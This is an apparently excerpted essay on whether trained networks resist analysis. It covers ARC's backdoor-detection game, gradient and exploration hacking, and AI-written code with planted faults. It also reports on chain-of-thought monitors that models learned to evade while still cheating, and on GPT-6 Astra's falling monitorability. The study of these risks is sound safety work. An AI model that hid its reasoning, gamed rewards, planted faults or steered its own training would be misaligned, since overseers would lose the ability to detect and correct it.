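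The clearest advantage is that a researcher with the weights can record every activation, change any one of them and repeat the run exactly. Much of the evidence above comes from such experiments, few of which would be possible on a worm that stops working when someone modifies it. Outsiders usually can't do this with the leading commercial models, because their weights are secret. Even with unlimited access, an experiment covers only the inputs that someone tries, so a network becomes easier to study but still not as easy to verify as a program whose parts have short summaries.

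## Whether training can produce obfuscated networks without an adversary

A trained network could become as hard to analyse as obfuscated code, even though nobody chose its weights to defeat an analyst. Gradient descent keeps changes that reduce the error, whether or not anyone can understand the resulting network. ARC has studied this possibility by treating training as if it were an adversary.

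### Training as the adversary

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) compares deceptive alignment to a *backdoor*, a change to a network that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger and much as before on all others. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it detects signs that training is over. In both cases, the network agrees with a well-behaved one on nearly all ordinary inputs and differs on rare ones. Training takes the attacker's role in the analogy because ordinary training, rather than a person, would produce the deceptive network.

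In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about the same work, Hilton (2024) calls it a worst-case assumption to treat training as an attacker. A defence that beats every possible attacker would also work against training, but one that fails against a clever attacker might still work against training, because nothing in training is hidden on purpose.

ARC says that in this approach an attacker without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues formalize this as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. The attacker picks an original function and a backdoored one, each of which outputs 0 or 1. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which. An attacker without constraints can pick two functions that disagree on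 a single input and make that input the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender can only guess.

The researchers therefore restrict the attacker. The attacker chooses the original function, the trigger is picked at random, and the attacker then chooses the backdoored function. The backdoored function must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.

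Under this rule, a defender with unlimited computing time can usually win if ε is small compared with 1/d. The number d is the *VC dimension* of the set of allowed functions, the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the given function's outputs, then takes a vote of their outputs on the input being checked. The samples mostly miss the altered inputs, so the vote approximates the original function. The defender raises an alarm if the vote differs from the given function's output. If d is 1,000 and the original and altered functions differ on at most one input in a million, this strategy wins at least 98.5% of the time.

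This success depends heavily on the trigger being random. In deceptive alignment, the trigger would depend on the network's own reasoning about whether it is in training, so a new model trained in a similar way might also turn out deceptive. ARC concedes that the strategy seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy. ARC also worries that many methods that favour simpler or more regular functions would favour deceptive alignment.

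### Cryptographic and loose obfuscation

If the defender must be efficient, the attacker wins even with a random trigger, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a function that combines a secret key K with the input and returns a bit that looks random to anyone without K. The attacker obfuscates this function to produce the original function in the game. To make the backdoored version, the attacker flips the function's output on the trigger before obfuscating it.

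The attacker uses indistinguishability obfuscation, together with a modified key that works on every input except the trigger. The text of the backdoored function therefore doesn't reveal what the original answer on the trigger was. The defender sees a random-looking bit in either case and can do only negligibly better than guessing. (Cryptographers had already shown how to plant a backdoor that nobody can efficiently detect by examining the network alone.)

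ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce something this precise. That seems right, since the construction needs exact calculations that a single wrong bit could ruin, while gradient descent makes many small changes that each reduce the error. But ARC finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, because most trained networks remain largely obscure to the people who try to understand them.

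An example in Christiano and colleagues' paper shows how little it can take to hide a trigger. These two formulas always give the same result:

```
plain:    (a and b and c) or (c and d)
tangled:  (((a or (b and d)) and b) or (c and d)) and c
```

Both formulas equal `c and d`, except when `a`, `b` and `c` are true and `d` is false, which is the backdoor. In a similar formula with 40 inputs, the first bracket of the plain version is true for only one input in about 550 billion, so a monitor that watches for rarely active parts would notice the trigger. In the tangled version, every combination of inputs to a gate occurs at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. The disguise uses no cryptography, and rewriting the formula removes it. But a researcher found this example by looking for an obstacle to such monitors, so it doesn't show that training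 produces anything similar.

### Not yet understood, or built to resist understanding

We would also expect to see ARC's evidence for loose obfuscation if networks were merely unfamiliar. A binary for an undocumented processor is unreadable until someone works out the processor's instructions. After that, every other binary for that processor becomes easier to read.

Code built to resist analysis is more narrowly aimed at particular methods. The worms that Moser and colleagues disguised evaded the detectors under test, but a different check would have caught them by their unusual mix of "call" and "return" instructions. When defenders learn to remove one kind of opaque predicate, obfuscators can switch to another.

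One way to distinguish obfuscated networks from those that are simply not yet understood is to develop a new analysis tool and try it on networks that other people trained before it existed. If the tool works about as well on those networks as on the ones its developers studied, the networks were simply not yet understood. But if networks are consistently harder to analyze with tools that existed during their training than with equally good tools that came later, something in the training process has probably selected against the older tools.

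ARC's essay reports no such comparison. Nanda and colleagues found the same method in many variants of one small network, which suggests that those networks were unfamiliar rather than obfuscated. ARC's failure to explain its 432-parameter network is compatible with either explanation.

### The training record as a key

In the cryptographic construction, anyone with K can immediately detect the backdoor by using K to compute the original answer for the given input and comparing it with the function's actual answer. If the two differ, the input is the trigger.

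A trained network has no secret key K, but its developers can record everything that determined the weights, including the random starting values and the training data. ARC hopes this record could help an analyst the way K helps the defender. Hilton suggests looking at the training data and watching the model during training to see when the backdoor appears.

Programmers do something similar with a program's source history, which version-control systems store change by change. If a program gives a wrong answer that an old version didn't give, a programmer can test the version halfway between them, then keep halving the remaining range until only one change is left. Twenty tests are enough to find the responsible change among a million. Someone with saved copies of a network could use the same method to find when a suspicious answer first appeared.

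The programmer's next step is then much easier, because the responsible change is often a few lines with a stated purpose. A training step, by contrast, typically makes small changes to a large share of the weights, and the record shows only which examples caused them. The behaviour may also have built up over thousands of steps. And the search can't begin until someone notices a suspicious answer, so a harmful answer that looks harmless won't prompt one.

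If the training run is exactly reproducible, its record must contain enough information to explain the network, because anyone could use it to rebuild the network. But K is short and comes with an efficient procedure for using it, whereas a large model's training record would be enormous and nobody has an equivalent procedure for it.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

A network might also be hard to analyse because its behaviour has no short explanation. ARC doubts that this happens when the behaviour is surprising. Its view comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes this as one of two principles Gowers uses to explain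 how mathematicians judge which unproved statements are likely to be true.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*. These are networks of logic gates in which each gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so one can recover the circuit's input from its output. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

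The conjecture is that there exists a checking algorithm V that takes a circuit C and an *advice string* π, runs in polynomial time (the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length), and satisfies two conditions:

- For every C that has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit without special structure. If n is 10, 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 10^445.

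Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The advice string only has to contain this fact. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with property P has advice of reasonable length that V can use, though the advice might be much less obvious.

Advice doesn't have to prove that a circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. If an input ends in n zeros, only its middle n bits affect whether the output also ends in n zeros. Those bits have 2^n possible settings, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of producing such an output and so violating the property. We would expect about one violation, with roughly a 37% chance of none. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property, and the unchanged bits may be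 the only structure that the advice could point out. If so, V will also accept many similar circuits that lack the property. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are rare.

If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean that every 3SAT formula without a solution has a short, quickly checkable proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt. ARC's version is much weaker. ARC expects that, if it is true, nobody can prove it from the usual axioms of mathematics.

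The conjecture matters for neural networks because they also behave surprisingly after training, making far fewer errors on their training data than networks with random weights. ARC believes that a trained network's structure explains this, but says it might give up that belief and change its research direction if the conjecture were refuted. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns one property of circuits and doesn't directly show that a network's good behaviour has a checkable explanation. Advice that falls short of a proof also can't guarantee that the network never misbehaves.

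### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

Advice that is short and easy to check is still of little use if nobody can find it. Suppose someone takes a reversible circuit that has property P for an obvious reason and obfuscates it into another reversible circuit. The advice could be the original circuit plus the obfuscator's random choices. V would repeat the obfuscation, confirm that it produces the given circuit, and accept. Someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no feasible way to find this advice.

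ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* replies to this objection that, given a formal way to check explanations, finding one is a search problem with an easily computed goal. But 3SAT is also such a problem, and nobody knows a method that always solves it quickly. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a better reply, which is to build the explanation during training. At each step, a second algorithm would update the explanation to account for what training added to the network. ARC conjectures that this need not take much more computation than training. In the example above, the second algorithm would have access to the obfuscator's random choices as it made them.

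In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, treats whether explanations exist and whether they can be found as separate questions. He considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He has some optimism because mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. However, people tend to notice patterns simple enough for them to describe, and gradient descent does not select for such patterns.

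### Outperforming random sampling

ARC now measures progress by whether its explanations help estimate how often a network behaves in a given way. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count how often the behavior occurs, which works badly for rare behaviors.

ARC illustrates the alternative with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analyst can tell from the structure of the network and the detector that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is about 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But if a single cause always produced all three conditions, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

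ARC calls its general aim the *matching sampling principle*. Every type of network should have an estimator, and every choice of weights should have an explanation not much longer than the weights. Given this explanation and the time needed to run the network N times, the estimator should be at least as accurate as the average of N random runs. ARC requires this accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't just contain the answer.

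The estimator must also base its estimate on the network's structure rather than extrapolate from examples. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and its known structure gives no reason to expect any output but 0. The estimator runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would suggest that the network always returns 1. ARC's estimator is allowed to count only the 100 cases it has checked, so it estimates the average output as 100 in 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until an explanation connects those inputs to the others. By the same standard, good behaviour in tests is no evidence about untested inputs unless something in the network explains both.

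The first substantial results concern networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates a network's average output by calculating how the statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code. With the computation needed for N samples, it could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

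Random weights are the easiest case because training has not added any structure. In a trained network, particular combinations of units can matter much more. ARC suspects that its estimator would need advice about which combinations to track, updated at every step of gradient descent, and it hasn't yet found a way to produce that advice. In a reply to a comment on *Returning to ARC*, ARC said it can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks". It has worked out a few tiny ones by hand, but it is looking for a method that scales as well as training does.

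## Whether a misaligned network could obfuscate itself

Unlike people who run Infer or Coverity on their own code, a misaligned AI system might have a reason to make inspection fail, because developers who discovered its aims would probably retrain it or decide not to release it. If it could act on that reason, a tool's success on other networks would be weak evidence that the tool works on this one.

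A network could end up hiding its aims in three ways. Training could favour networks that a detector misses (selection), a model could influence its own training (intent), or an AI system could write the code that trains and checks its successors (authorship). Selection doesn't require the model to intend to hide anything.

### Selection

Suppose that of 100 trained networks, 90 are harmless, 9 are misaligned in a way that a detector catches, and 1 is misaligned in a way that it misses. If developers discard every network the detector flags, 91 remain, and 1 of those is misaligned. The misaligned share falls from 10% to about 1.1%, so the detector is well worth using, but rerunning it won't catch the misaligned network that remains.

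The detector becomes less reliable if developers also use its verdicts to train the model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and gradient descent makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Suppose a coding task is worth 10 points, an honest attempt succeeds half the time, and cheating always earns full points. The developers add a monitor that reads the chain of thought and deducts 8 points for any mention of cheating.

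| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 5 |
| Cheating that the reasoning mentions | 2 |
| Cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention | 10 |

The penalty makes open cheating score worse than honesty, as the developers intended. But cheating without mentioning it scores best, so if the model ever does this, even by chance, training will make it more common.

In 2025 Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI tested this on a reasoning model that cheated on coding tasks. They used a second model to monitor its chain of thought, and lowered the reward when the monitor detected an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed it. The researchers recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the model's behaviour improves less as a result, so that the chain of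 thought remains useful for monitoring.

Companies have since applied such pressure by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that some graders could read the chain of thought while they scored recent models. The review adds that a similar mistake at Anthropic affected 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three Claude models. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents there.

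OpenAI checked for damage and found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a standard measure of how well monitors work stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is effects too rare to show up in averages. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a misaligned aim in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, the penalty would affect only 15 of every million training attempts. A large enough training run might still teach the model to stop mentioning the aim. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such statements.

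OpenAI also cited experiments in which the models' reasoning didn't change substantially, even though nearly all of them had more training attempts under such pressure than the released models did. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, but the pressure may affect rare mentions of bad aims differently. Even in Redwood's bad scenario, the chain of thought would probably reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had a bad aim.

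### Intent

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimization* for when a trained model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some aim. That aim may differ from what its developers trained it for. *Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) suggested that a deceptive model of this kind might act so as to make gradient descent change it in a particular way.

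In Hubinger's main example, developers have a reliable tool for detecting deceptive reasoning but can use it only once, after training. A deceptive model with this information could predict that they would catch it. It might therefore try to steer its training towards something resembling obfuscated code, a later version that behaves the same way out of habit and has no deceptive reasoning for the tool to find.

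Hubinger illustrates how a model could influence gradient descent by describing one that checks whether its aim has changed and performs terribly if it has. Changing the aim would then increase the error that gradient descent is supposed to reduce.

A small calculation shows why this doesn't work as stated. Suppose a single weight `m` represents the aim. It starts at 0, but the error on the training task is (1 − m)², which is lowest at 1. The model also checks `m` and fails completely if `m` is more than 0.1 away from 0. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the error at the current value. At 0 the slope is −2 with or without the check, because the check has no effect until `m` reaches 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, `m` moves to 0.02, then to 0.0396, and on the sixth step to about 0.114. The model then fails, and gradient descent starts to change the weights that cause the failure.

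The model also cannot make every small change to `m` raise the error significantly. Where the error curve is smooth and its slope is not zero, if a tiny increase in `m` raises the error, an equally tiny decrease lowers it by about the same amount. To keep `m` where it is, the model would need a slope of exactly zero, and tiny changes to its aim would then have almost no effect on the error. Hubinger later stopped endorsing this version of the argument.

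The same reasoning suggests that gradient hacking is extremely difficult in general, at least when the training examples are fixed. If one part of a network makes the answers worse to protect an aim, gradient descent simultaneously weakens that part, the inputs it relies on and the connections through which it acts. The model can't shield them from these changes. It also can't trade a higher error now for a lower one later, because each update depends only on the current error.

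This argument applies to an idealised form of gradient descent. In practice, among other departures from the ideal, developers cap very large updates and training is slow in some regions, so a harmful part might survive for longer than it would in theory. But developers know about most of these departures and can watch for them, for instance by checking whether updates to the same weights keep hitting the cap.

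Attempts to build a gradient hacker have mostly failed. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a long discussion among people who tried to construct one by hand and found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. A commenter on Hubinger's post tried to train a digit classifier to make a deliberate mistake that would survive further training. Ordinary training still corrected the mistake, though the commenter admitted to not having tried very hard.

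*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues less directly, from attempts to make the safety properties of language models survive *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model further on examples with given answers. The researchers who made these attempts controlled the weights, the data and the training method, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning could consistently undo one well-known method. A model that can influence only its own internal activity and outputs has fewer options, so resisting fine-tuning should be harder for it. This is reasonable evidence about current models under this kind of training, but the post notes that methods for resisting changes may improve and that the argument doesn't cover other kinds of training.

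Reinforcement learning gives a model more influence over its training because its own attempts become the training data. A chess program that never tries an opening can't learn from its own games how good that opening is. A model that deliberately avoided certain attempts could prevent training from reinforcing them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could do so on some tasks, but that monitors could detect these simple forms of resistance. Since the researchers trained the models to resist, this doesn't show that a model would learn to do so during ordinary training.

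Hubinger proposed running the detection tools throughout training, to catch deception before the model can act on it. He also favoured methods that compare successive versions of a network. The tools would have to use little enough compute to run often. Developers would also need to respond carefully to an alarm, because training the model until the alarm stops may select for deception that the tools miss.

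### Authorship

An AI system that writes code can choose the text of that code as directly as a malware author can. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and it may be too low because the attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically by other software.

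In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equally good. If they are right, each change may be about as readable as before, despite the increase in volume.

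OpenAI's agents also contribute to its AI research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, they rarely did high-level planning in the first eight months of 2026. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People therefore still look at much of this work in progress, though someone who helps an agent past an obstacle doesn't necessarily check everything else it wrote.

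At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude reads proposed code changes before anyone can merge them. Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But the test covered accidental bugs, which Anthropic attributes to its engineers, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer would detect a fault that Claude had planted.

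Deliberate faults are harder to catch than accidental ones because the author can choose among them. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of faults. About one in ten accidental faults gets through, but an author who can privately run the same reviewer needs only about ten attempts, on average, to find a fault the reviewer misses. If the author and the reviewer are copies of the same model, a misaligned author might not need to test the code at all, because the reviewer might share its aims and let the fault through.

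Reviewers of AI-written code nevertheless have advantages that a virus scanner lacks. They receive the source code and its history, and they can reject any change that is hard to follow. Type checkers and proof assistants apply the same rules no matter who wrote the code, so a company could require a proof that a change causes no memory errors.

These tools check only properties that someone can specify. A change to the training data may be flawless as code and still affect which aims the next model learns, and nobody can write a specification that rules this out. Whoever makes such a change has only indirect control over the result, however, because gradient descent still sets the weights. An AI system with permission to replace the weights would be closer to the attacker in ARC's backdoor game. Developers can prevent this with ordinary access controls, which are much easier to specify than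 good aims.

The table compares the three routes with a malware author.

| | Can test against the detector? | Can edit directly? | Can try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware author | Often, on a private copy | Yes | Yes |
| Selection | Only if the detector's verdict affects training | No, training makes many small changes | Yes, at every training step |
| Intent | Only if the model knows enough about the detector | No, only through its own activity and outputs | Only until developers catch it |
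| Authorship | If the AI system can run the reviewer or read its comments | Yes for code, usually not for weights | Yes, unless rejected changes raise suspicion |

Selection is the only one of the three that researchers have clearly observed in training without giving the network a goal of hiding. It is also the easiest to limit, because developers decide which detectors affect the reward.

### Detectors kept out of training

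Developers can train with some detectors and keep others for testing. Suppose they penalise whatever detector A flags but never use detector B in training. At first A flags 10% of the model's answers and B flags 8%. If both figures fall to 1%, the model's behaviour has probably improved. If A's figure falls to 1% but B's only to 7%, the model has mostly learned to avoid A. This comparison works only if B can catch what A misses, so B should rely on different evidence, for example the model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

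A held-out detector gradually loses its value if developers keep retraining until it raises no alarm. Suppose every training run produces a misaligned model, and B misses each one with probability 5%. After 20 independent runs, the chance that at least one model has passed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Developers who release the first model that passes would then release a misaligned model that B can't catch. They should therefore treat an alarm from B as a reason to find out what went wrong, and keep count of how often they have used B.

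Defending against deliberate obfuscation also depends on what the model can learn about the detector. A tool that researchers develop after training is safest in this respect, because it can't have affected the weights and the training data can't describe it. For AI-written code, the equivalent is a reviewer that the coding agent can't run and whose detailed comments it never receives.

OpenAI has used the same principle in testing resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker model that had not produced any training data. OpenAI also built some of its alignment tests after training. In an update on 9 September, the company cautioned that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

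Even strictly keeping graders away from the chain of thought may not keep it informative. Redwood Research points out that training on a model's final answers can also change its written reasoning. Companies also train new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model might inherit uninformative reasoning from a predecessor. Redwood therefore thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on this separation.

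### The monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. In earlier work, the company found that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this lack of control as reassuring for safety.

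OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. The company saw no evidence that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it called for auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

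The same document calls Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because OpenAI improved how it grades models during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is good news if the flags come from visible actions. But if they depend partly on what the model writes in its reasoning, lower monitorability could explain some of the fall, so the two results are hard to interpret separately.

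Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, is concerned too. According to The Stack, he wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now" and that the company would investigate why monitorability was falling. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found it extremely concerning that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". TNW also mentions reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company deliberately made the reasoning less visible to improve performance.

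The decline doesn't show that Astra has aims to hide. A more capable model may simply need to write down fewer steps, as a skilled person does in mental arithmetic. It may also have learned uninformative reasoning from older models or through pressure from graders. These causes need different remedies, and developers can't tell them apart from monitorability scores alone. They could retrain a smaller model several times, changing one suspected cause each time, and measure which change restores the missing information. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to check whether its grading accident had affected the monitorability score, and found that it hadn't.
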